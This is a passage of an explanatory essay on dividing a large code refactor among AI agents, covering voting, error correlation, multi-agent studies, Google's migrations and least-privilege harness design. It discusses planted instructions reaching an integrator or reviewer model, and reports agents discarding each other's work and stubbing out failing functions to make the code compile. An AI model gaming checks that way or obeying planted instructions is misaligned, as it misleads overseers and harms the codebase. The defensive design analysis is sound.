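On average only 1.2 files are wrong, but the job as a whole fails about seven times in ten. If checks catch and repair nine errors in ten, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of complete success rises to

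0.999¹²⁰ ≈ 0.89

Checks also raise false alarms. A reviewer that catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct edits would find about one real error and raise about six false alarms, and somebody would have to investigate all seven.

These figures assume that errors are independent, but the workers share a model, an orchestrator and much of their task descriptions. Suppose the workers never make mistakes of their own, but the orchestrator has a 1% chance of giving them all the wrong meaning of the timeout. Each edit is still right 99% of the time, and the average number of wrong files is still 1.2. But the whole job now succeeds 99% of the time, and in the other 1% of cases all 120 files are wrong. Errors that occur together can therefore make complete success more likely than the formula predicts.

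However, it is always harmful for a check to share the errors of the work it checks. If the reviewer and the worker misunderstand the timeout in the same way, the reviewer will approve the mistake. If checks caught only half the errors instead of nine in ten, the chance of complete success would fall from 89% to 55%.

### Voting on very small steps

One way to check a step is to have a model do it several times and compare the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER that does this for every step of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575.

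MAKER handles each move as follows:

1. A program gives the model the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model returns the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The program discards the answer if it is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since both are signs of confused reasoning.
4. The program keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
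5. It adds the winning move to the solution and passes the new position to the next call.

Let p be the chance that a single answer is right. In the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with one another. The chance that the vote picks the right answer is then

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and the chance of completing s steps without an error is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

The table shows this formula's results when each answer is right 99% of the time. With k = 1, the first answer always wins, so there is effectively no vote.

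| Lead required (k) | 120 steps | 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 34% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 98.9% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per step. But the agents have to vote after every step. If each agent made many moves before a vote, two agents would rarely produce the same sequence, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per vote.

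Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model whose error rate on these steps was well below 1%, with a required lead of three votes. MAKER completed the whole solution without an error. Nearly all the steps needed only the first few votes, but one took 18 rounds, so even here the errors weren't perfectly uniform. Discarding suspicious answers mattered mainly for steps like that one. It reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

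### Why Towers of Hanoi suits voting better than code does

The puzzle has several properties that code lacks. Its whole state fits in a short prompt, while the right edit to a billing script may depend on another package. Each step also has one correct answer, so a program can tally votes by counting exact matches, but two correct versions of a function seldom match character for character. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could check whether two answers are equivalent, but that check could be wrong too.

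The prompt also contains the strategy for solving the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and MAKER tests only the ability to carry out a plan. They assume somebody has already divided the task into steps. But in the refactor, the workers discover some of the steps as they go, such as changing a helper function.

Voting also requires that no wrong answer be more likely than the right one. When p is below one half, (1 − p)/p is greater than 1, and requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports this problem in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where the player swaps two groups of n pieces along a row. On most moves o4-mini was almost always right, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time.

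| Pieces in each group | Moves | Solved with voting | Solved with LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |

Voting that worked for a million moves in one puzzle therefore failed within 200 in another. Pushkin and Abbé propose an alternative, LEAD, which gives the model more information when the votes disagree. The model predicts eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the previous one, and the system votes on what these overlapping predictions imply for the current move. A mistake may become obvious a few moves later, when the position no longer makes sense. The hard moves also differed between models, so a mixture of models might do better than repeated votes from one.

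Researchers have found the same kind of shared error in code for decades. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program, and their versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

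Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But if the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed less than once on average. About two-thirds of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed, while the others averaged about 416 failures, so a vote among programs with the same fault gave no protection against it.

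*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of programs, using 224 contest problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, that share fell below 30%.

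In the refactor, voting suits small labels such as "customer waiting" or "overnight job" because a program can compare them exactly. A misleading name like `quick_lookup` could still fool every voter, though. A check that runs the code is often better because it doesn't rely on another model's reading. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It relates MAKER to a theory of error correction based on sound local checks, but leaves out general debate between models, whose messages can be persuasive and wrong.

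### Teams with and without a central check

Whether central checking is worth the overhead depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. The 2026 version covers 260 configurations of model, team and benchmark, up from 180 in the version ZURB described. It uses six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers matched the token budgets of teams and single agents.

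The best result was in financial analysis, where an orchestrator with subagents raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. The subagents could study company filings, news and operations separately before the orchestrator combined their findings. The worst result was in PlanCraft, a test of planning in Minecraft. Agents working independently scored 17.0%, compared with 56.8% for a single agent, a relative loss of 70.0%. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. An orchestrated team assigned recipe research and inventory checks to separate agents, although neither job needed its own agent.

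On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, every type of team did worse than a single agent, by 2.1% to 14.9%. Each configuration attempted only 20 of these problems, so each score is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

The table gives averages across all the benchmarks. A turn is one exchange in which a model reasons and responds.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Turns | Error amplification |
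|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, outputs joined without checking | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate with one another | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator with subagents | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator, with messages between subagents | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The error amplification figure of 17.2 for independent agents measures the extra work that coordination failures caused, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the tokens in the agents' records. It doesn't mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.2, from 53.4% with one agent to 63.0% with independent agents.

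The researchers also built a statistical model to predict performance from the language model, the task and the arrangement of agents. It explained only about 37% of the variation in results held back for testing, or 41% with a different measure of the language model's ability. It was better at ranking the arrangements, and picked the best one in 87% of held-out cases. But the term for error amplification was not statistically significant (p = 0.658), and Kim and colleagues conclude that other features of coordination explain the differences better. They also gave each arrangement the same amplification figure on every benchmark, so the effect of amplification is hard to separate from that of the arrangement's other features.

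The drop from 17.2 to 4.4 is therefore weak evidence that a central check works by stopping errors from spreading. The completion rates are more useful. Teams with an orchestrator completed about nine percentage points more tasks than independent agents, and the same share as a single agent that used about a quarter as many turns.

The study's most robust finding is that teams of agents help less when a single agent already does well. When a single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding agents tended to lower performance. Current models exceed that rate on many coding tasks, which weakens the case for dividing a job to get better results, but not for dividing it to limit permissions, which the study didn't test.

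### The limit on speed-up

Teams can also save time, but integration limits how much, because most of it can't start until the workers finish. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the limit. If a fraction f of the work can run in parallel and N workers share it equally, the job becomes faster by a factor of at most

1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

Suppose the refactor would take one agent ten hours, nine for editing and one for integration. Only the editing can run in parallel, so f is 0.9.

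| Arrangement | Editing | Integration | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 9 hours | 1 hour | 1.0 |
| 30 workers | 18 minutes | 1 hour | 7.7 |
| 120 workers | 4.5 minutes | 1 hour | 9.3 |
| 30 workers, one of which takes an hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 5.0 |
| 30 workers, slower integration | 18 minutes | 2 hours | 4.3 |

No number of workers can make this job ten times faster. Four times as many workers save less than 14 minutes, while an extra hour of integration cancels much of the benefit of having a team. Integration is likely to take extra time because the agent combining the work doesn't already know what changed, as it would if it had edited all the files itself. One slow worker also delays everyone. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) allows for this by adding the time spent assigning and combining the work to the time taken by the slowest subtask.

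In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested Amdahl's law with teams of up to five agents. Each team had 20 programming subtasks, and the researchers varied how many depended on one another. As the law predicts, teams sped up most when the subtasks were independent. Even then, they generally fell short of the law's limit on speedup, although the shortfall was not significant for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

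The median speed-up was 1.36 when the researchers assigned the subtasks beforehand. When the agents divided the work themselves, it was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent. Those teams overwrote one another's files and started subtasks too early. They had a median of 19 test failures, compared with 4 for the teams with assigned work. For subtasks that mostly depended on one another, assigned teams worked 1.13 times as fast as one agent but used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens.

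An agent that integrates the other agents' work can become a bottleneck. Cursor made one agent responsible for quality control and resolving conflicts, but found that this created more bottlenecks than it solved. According to The Decoder, the team with that integrator recorded about 1,000 sets of changes an hour, and a later team reached 1,000 a second, which was too many for Git. No single agent could review each change at that rate. But without an integrator, something else has to check that the changes work together.

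### The integrator's privileges

An agent that integrated all the changes in the refactor would need to read every worker's output, write to any of the 120 files and run the full tests. It might also need to send the result to the company's shared server. These are most of the permissions that dividing the job was supposed to remove.

An integrator with broad write access can undo much of this benefit. Thirty workers with write access to four files each have a total exposure of 480 file-steps. If an integrator keeps write access to all 120 files during one merging step and nine repair steps, it adds 1,200 file-steps, which is over 70% of the team's total exposure.

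The integrator also reads every worker's output. If each of 30 outputs independently had a 1% chance of containing a planted instruction, there would be a 26% chance that at least one reached the integrator. An attacker who can't do much through a worker with access to four files could use that worker's report to reach the integrator, which has the widest permissions.

Some of this breadth is useful. Banu points out that a coordinator has to receive all the outputs to combine them, so it can compare them with little extra work. An integrator that sees every package could notice that two workers gave the timeout different meanings, though it needs only read access to do so.

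Meyerson and colleagues argue that very small steps would make AI systems safer, because developers could restrict and audit each agent more closely. MAKER keeps this advantage when it combines the results, because a simple loop adds each winning move to a list and no agent has to understand or change the whole solution. Joining 30 packages takes more judgement, but ordinary software can still do a large part of it.

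### Ways to shrink the integrator

Merging is the easiest part to do without a model. A deterministic program can copy each worker's files into a fresh copy of the repository and reject any file outside that worker's grant. For the shared configuration file, each worker can submit a package name and a number of seconds, and the program writes the entry only if the worker owns that package. The program needs write access to every file, but it won't follow instructions hidden in a comment.

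The program will still merge harmful code if a worker submits it, and it can't resolve incompatible changes to the same lines. A model could resolve them without access to the repository. The harness would show the model both versions and the purpose of each, and accept only replacement text for those lines.

The full tests run code from all 30 packages, so they need isolation too. The harness can put the merged copy in a sandbox with no credentials or network access, run the tests and then delete the sandbox. Tests that need a database can use a temporary one filled with invented records.

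The test results also need care, because an error message can contain a planted instruction. The harness could number the tests before the refactor begins and give the orchestrator only the numbers of those that fail. The worker that makes the repair would receive the full message but could write to only a few files. The code under test could still falsify the results, because it often runs in the same process as the tests. Some checks should therefore run outside that process, for example by sending requests to the finished program and comparing its replies with the expected ones.

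Repairs can go to workers with new, narrow grants. If a failure involves two packages, a worker needs write access to eight files instead of 120. This takes extra time, because the worker has to learn about the problem from the beginning, and a wrong guess about which package is at fault wastes a round of tests. A single integrator with wide access could trace the failure into any package.

Dividing integration in this way would give the following permissions:

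| Part | Who or what does it | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Ordinary program | All submitted files | A fresh copy of the repository |
| Testing | Sandboxed process | The merged copy | Temporary files |
| Review | Agent or person | All changes and the surrounding code | Nothing |
| Repair | Worker | Relevant code and error messages | The files named in its grant |
| Publishing | Ordinary program | The approved version | The company's shared server |

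The publishing program would hold the server credentials and accept only the exact version that passed the tests and the review. It would check the version by its hash, as L3M does. No model would then have both broad write access and the means to publish.

The reviewer still has considerable authority, because its approval lets the changes through. If the reviewer is a model, a planted instruction could cause it to approve a harmful edit. A program can reduce the judgement needed by separating out edits that only add a timeout from an approved list. A person could then review the rest, including any change to a helper function or build script.

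## A codebase-wide refactor, step by step

Engineers divided changes like the one to `fetch_record` into separately checked parts long before agents could write code. Google described its method in detail and later used it to manage edits written by language models.

### How Google divides a large change

Most Google projects share one repository. According to Henderson, in *Software Engineering at Google*, only the listed owners of each part can approve changes to it, and a few sensitive areas also restrict who can read them. Wright, in *Large-Scale Changes*, adds that any engineer may edit any file and send the edit to the file's owners for review. Engineers can therefore propose changes to far more code than they can approve changes to.

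Wright uses "large-scale change" for a set of related edits that engineers can't practically submit all at once. Someone is always changing the repository, so an edit to thousands of files would keep running into conflicts. An engineer usually generates the edits with a program, and a tool called Rosie then handles them as follows:

1. Rosie splits the edits into smaller changes, called shards, along the boundaries between projects and owners.
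2. It runs every test that depends, directly or indirectly, on the files in a shard.
3. It sends the shard to a suitable reviewer, and adds others if that person doesn't respond.
4. It submits the shard after approval and a final round of checks.

Small shards make failures much easier to trace. Wright notes that finding the cause of a failed test is straightforward in a change of 25 files and extremely hard in one of 10,000. Sharding also means running the same tests many times, which Google accepts because engineers' time costs more than computing.

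Local owners trusted the engineers behind these changes so much that they often gave the changes only a cursory review. Google now sends a shard to its owners only when the review requires their knowledge of the code. The rest go to a "global approver", who is authorized to approve changes anywhere in the repository. This person uses software to approve edits that match an expected pattern and examines the others by hand. The global approver has far more authority than any local owner, but may also check the edits more carefully.

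### Keeping the old and new forms working together

Each shard has to work whether or not the others have gone in. If the first shard of the refactor made the timeout compulsory, every call without one would fail until the last shard arrived. Engineers avoid this with a period in which both forms work. Wright mentions forwarding functions, where the old function stays in place and passes its calls to the new one. For `fetch_record`, an optional argument is enough:

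```
def fetch_record(customer_id): ...                # before
def fetch_record(customer_id, timeout=None): ...  # during
def fetch_record(customer_id, timeout): ...       # after
```

In the middle version, a call without a timeout behaves as it did before. Workers can change the 400 calls in any order, and a stalled worker doesn't block the others.

Splitting a refactor into steps is harder when components exchange values whose type is changing. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from Joda-Time, an older Java date and time library, to Java's standard one. Google couldn't change thousands of uses at once, so engineers had to put conversion functions wherever a migrated component met an unmigrated one. A program grouped files that depended on one another, and a model changed the files in each group together.

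This worked for many small and medium groups, and engineers estimated that it saved about 89% of the time on the small ones. Some groups were very large and had to go in a careful order. The program also missed connections that components made through the Guice framework. A survey of `fetch_record` could miss calls for a similar reason.

### Google's migrations with language models

Google also had to change many of its ID numbers from 32 to 64 bits before it ran out of them. Developers had once done this by hand for a single ID, which took about two years. Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, describe a system that divides the work this way:

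1. A code index finds every reference to the ID, then references to those references, up to five steps away.
2. Ordinary rules sort out the places that clearly need a change, might need one or don't need one, and leave the rest for a developer.
3. A model receives a whole file with suggested line numbers, and returns its edits as text.
4. Software discards edits that only change spacing, don't build or fail the tests. It also asks the model whether each change was necessary.
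5. A developer inspects the results and sends them to the code's owners.

The model needs almost no privileges, because other software finds the files, applies the edits and runs the tests. In twelve months, three developers completed 39 migrations with 595 sets of changes, which went to 306 reviewers on 149 teams. The model made 69% of the edits, measured in characters. The developers estimated that the work took half as long as before, but they had helped develop the system and there was no controlled comparison.

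People made about a quarter of the changes entirely by hand. Some tests compared results with stored files that only special tools could update, and the system couldn't run those tools. The generated code in the refactor would cause the same problem unless some part of the system had permission to run the generator. The two largest migrations also needed a gradual release into live services, which the system did not automate.

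In another migration, Nikolov and colleagues updated 5,359 test files from one version of a testing library to the next in three months. The team committed about 87% of the model's code unchanged. Reviewers couldn't keep up, so the team limited how many changes it generated each week. Nikolov and colleagues also found that having a model plan the work was often unnecessary and added complexity.

The share of such work that needs a model can be small. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 38,156 sets of changes that Google made so that its software could run on Arm as well as x86 processors. Rosie generated 84% of these sets, many of which added one line to a configuration file. Rosie's sets made up only 14% of the changed lines, but line counts are a poor guide to difficulty here, because 19 trivial changes accounted for 32% of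 all changed lines.

For errors that a fixed procedure couldn't handle, Google built an agent that calls one subordinate agent to repair builds and another to repair tests. The researchers tested it by reversing 245 of the original changes, and it fixed 30% of the resulting failures. The agent used a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and current models would probably do better. These repairs needed much wider permissions than the one-line edits, since the agent had to search the code, edit it and run builds and tests.

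### Refactoring benchmarks

Dividing a refactor among agents doesn't seem to make the result more accurate. *RefactorPlatform* (Ben Amor, Mali and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 multi-file tasks from RefactorBench, a 2025 benchmark. A single agent that could retrieve relevant code completed 86% of the tasks, while a team of agents completed 66%, all of which the single agent also completed.

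The method of retrieval mattered as much as the number of agents. Dividing code by its structure gave success rates 25 to 30 percentage points higher than cutting it into fixed-length pieces. Agents that retrieved fixed-length pieces did worse than agents with no retrieval. A worker in the refactor could therefore have permission to read the right file and still do badly because its search tool returned half a function.

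Agents also do much better when someone has already specified the change. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 large refactorings that human developers made in 87 repositories. The score combines the projects' own tests with rules that check whether the new pattern has replaced the old one. The best agent scored 69.6% with detailed instructions, but no agent reached 8% when given only a general area to improve. Having agents propose several refactorings and then picking the one closest to the developers' choice raised the best score to only 20.6%.

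The second test measures agreement with the original developers, so it penalises good designs that differ from theirs. The low scores show that an agent is unlikely to choose the design a team had in mind unless the team describes it, but they don't show that the agents' designs were bad.

A high score on such benchmarks gives little information about permissions. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), which covers large refactorings in several programming languages, counts a task as solved if the final code passes every test, regardless of which commands the agent ran.

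### Large projects by teams of agents

In 2026 several developers published accounts of much larger jobs. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes a compiler that agents wrote from scratch. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, covers two projects at Cursor: a new web browser and a change of framework in Cursor's own code. Sumner, in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how agents translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust.

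| Project | Agents at once | Time | Cost | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | just under $20,000 | 100,000 lines |
| Web browser | hundreds | about a week | not stated | over 1 million lines |
| Cursor's change of framework | not stated | over 3 weeks | not stated | 266,000 additions, 193,000 deletions |
| Bun in Rust | about 64 | 11 days | about $165,000 | over 1 million lines |

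Carlini and Sumner work at Anthropic, and Lin wrote for Cursor, so these are companies' accounts of their own technology. Only the last two projects started from working code, as the refactor does.

Carlini's agents had no orchestrator. Each worked in its own container without internet access and claimed a task by adding a text file to the shared repository. The container limited the harm from mistakes. When one agent accidentally killed every shell process, including the one running it, only its own session ended.

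The arrangement worked well while there were many separate failing tests. It broke down when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, because they all found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by having the harness compile most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in that selection, so each agent could look for faults in different files. Some pairs of files still failed when compiled together, though each worked alone.

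New features also kept breaking old ones, even after Carlini added stricter automatic checks. Chris Lattner, who has built several major compilers, reviewed the result and compared it to "a competent textbook implementation", in a passage Willison quotes in *The Claude C Compiler*.

Cursor first had its agents coordinate through a shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing. Agents held the locks for so long that 20 of them did about as much work as two or three. Cursor then separated planners from workers. Each worker edited its own copy of the repository and returned a single report with its results and any concerns. The change of framework passed Cursor's automatic checks, but Lin wrote that it "still needs careful review".

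Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that requiring every set of changes to be free of errors made matters worse. One small mistake could halt the whole system while workers left their own tasks to fix the same problem. Cursor decided to tolerate a low rate of errors and fix them before a release. Narrow write permissions would have kept workers on their own tasks, but they would then have had to wait for a repair. Testing each worker's edits against an unchanging copy of the code avoids that wait, because a new mistake elsewhere can't affect the result.

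Sumner prepared more thoroughly for the Bun project, with a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust and a trial on three of the 1,448 files. One agent then translated each file, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. About two minutes into the full run, agents began using Git commands that hid or discarded one another's unfinished work. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands. This seems to have worked, but a harness that blocked the commands would have been more certain to work.

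Some of Bun's tests fill the disk or start about 10,000 processes. Sumner wrote that these needed stronger isolation than a polite request, and used the operating system to limit memory and processing power. The machine still crashed several times. When the agents had to make all the code compile, they replaced some failing functions with empty ones until Sumner tightened the instructions.

Bun's test suite, with over a million checks, passed before the merge, but developers found 19 new faults afterwards, all of which they have fixed. In one, the translated code made a necessary function call inside a debugging check. Rust leaves such checks out of release builds, so the feature worked during testing but failed in the release build. This is a good reason to release the refactor's changes gradually even if every test passes.

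Anthropic's *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* recommends letting only one program rebuild the software. Agents write their fixes, and this program collects them, builds once and reruns the affected tests. This is meant to save time, since a build can take minutes. It would also let a harness withhold shell access from every agent that writes fixes.

### A plan for `fetch_record`

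The refactor could combine these methods in five phases. The table shows what each participant would be allowed to do. All figures that follow are illustrative.

| Phase | Who or what does it | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Search program | Whole repository | Nothing |
| | Models without tools | Code around one call | Nothing |
| | One agent, for unclear calls | Whole repository | Nothing |
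| Compatibility layer | One agent | The function, its helpers and their tests | Three files |
| Shards | Script, for ordinary calls | The listed files | The listed calls |
| | Workers, for unusual calls | Whole repository | One file each |
| Integration | Merging and testing programs | All submitted changes | A disposable copy |
| | Repair workers | Relevant code and errors | Up to eight files each |
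| Removal of the old form | One agent | The function and a log of its calls | One file |

The survey has to find every call and determine which timeout it needs. A search program lists the calls, and models without tools label them from the surrounding code. Suppose they label 330 of the 400 calls and mark the other 70 as unsure. An agent that can read the whole repository, but can't edit or send anything, settles 60 of those, and developers decide the last ten. The likely failures are a missed call and a confident but wrong label, such as one caused by the misleading name `quick_lookup`. A developer therefore checks a sample of labels from every package, including those the models labeled easily.

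In the second phase, one agent makes the timeout optional. It also changes the shared test stand-ins and any helper functions to accept a timeout. These changes must come before anyone adds a timeout to a call, because a stand-in that accepts only a customer number would then fail. The agent needs to know whether the timeout covers one attempt or all retries together, so the developers should write that down before it starts.

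The main danger in this phase is a default timeout that changes existing behaviour. A default of two seconds, for example, would cut off the overnight billing run. The existing tests should therefore pass before anyone edits a call. The agent can change only three files, but all 400 calls depend on them, so a developer should read every line it changes. The function should also record each call that arrives without a timeout, which gives the developers a list from running code to compare with the survey's.

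Next, a script adds the approved timeouts to the calls, package by package, much as Rosie would, and an ordinary program can confirm that the script changed nothing else. Suppose 18 files contain calls that the script can't safely rewrite, perhaps because the code passes `fetch_record` to another function instead of calling it directly. Each of those files goes to a worker, along with the approved label and the agreed meaning of the timeout.

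Another worker edits the specification for the generated code, and a fixed program then runs the generator in a sandbox. The script fills in the shared configuration file from the approved numbers. A worker may still choose a poor workaround or add code just to satisfy a test, so the package's owner should review every edit that the script didn't make.

During integration, a program merges the shards and runs the full tests. If a test fails, Carlini's method can help to find the cause. The compatibility layer lets changed and unchanged packages work together, so the harness can put half of the 30 packages back to their old versions and run the test again. If the failure disappears, one of those packages contributed to it. Halving the suspects each time finds a single faulty package in about

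log₂ 30 ≈ 5

rounds. A failure that needs two changed packages takes longer to trace. A repair worker may then fix the wrong side of the boundary between two packages, for instance by making a helper ignore the timeout, so the owners of both should review the repair.

The last phase makes the timeout compulsory. Before that, a new search should find no calls in the old form, and the log should show none over a period long enough to include rare jobs, such as a month-end report. Developers can add more of them during the refactor by copying existing code. Google has a tool that warns reviewers when somebody adds a new use of an outdated function, and a similar check would help. If a forgotten call fails after the change, making the timeout optional again takes one line.

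Under these assumptions, models would have write access for 77 file-steps, compared with 14,400 for a single agent with all 120 files open throughout. This total is based on six repairs, each of which edits one file but has all eight files open, because nobody can name the exact file before tracing the fault. The repairs would account for 48 of the 77 file-steps. The total excludes the script because it isn't a model.

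### How far three kinds of refactor can be narrowed

In a mechanical replacement, the text at each place determines the right edit. Google's update of its testing library was close to mechanical, as was its addition of a line to thousands of configuration files. A script can make such edits, and so can a model that receives a file and returns a new version. Neither needs a shell, a network connection or the rest of the repository, so permissions can be extremely narrow. The main limit on speed is how quickly people can review the results.

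The change to `fetch_record` alters a contract between modules, as the move from Joda-Time did, so the right edit in one module depends on code in another. Once the old and new forms work together, each worker can still have write access to only one file, but read access is much harder to narrow. Repairs also need wider permissions than the planned edits, and whoever defines the new contract affects every module that uses it.

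A redesign is the hardest to narrow, because nobody knows at the start which files belong together. Sumner wanted to split Bun's code into about 100 separately compiled packages, but the code had circular dependencies. A first attempt to untangle them before the translation wasn't enough. Agents had to work out where the code should go, and moving it revealed about 16,000 compiler errors. When Cursor's agents split their browser into packages, the repository was badly broken for days before they fixed it. In both cases, any list of permitted files would have been a guess, and a wrong guess would have blocked necessary work.

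A harness can still limit where a redesign happens by letting an agent change any file in a disposable copy of the repository, without credentials, network access or any means of publishing the result. Mike Krieger of Anthropic used disposable runs when redesigning a Python program in TypeScript, though to improve the design rather than for security. He ran the whole migration three times, discarded the first two results, and kept the improved rules for the next attempt.

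Developers can therefore use the first attempts at a redesign to find the boundaries. Once they have a written plan, much of the remaining work is mechanical edits and changes to known contracts, which can be done with narrow permissions. The plan comes from an agent that has read the entire codebase, including any instructions planted in it. A person should read the plan before the harness turns it into permissions, since a misplaced boundary would give many workers the wrong files.
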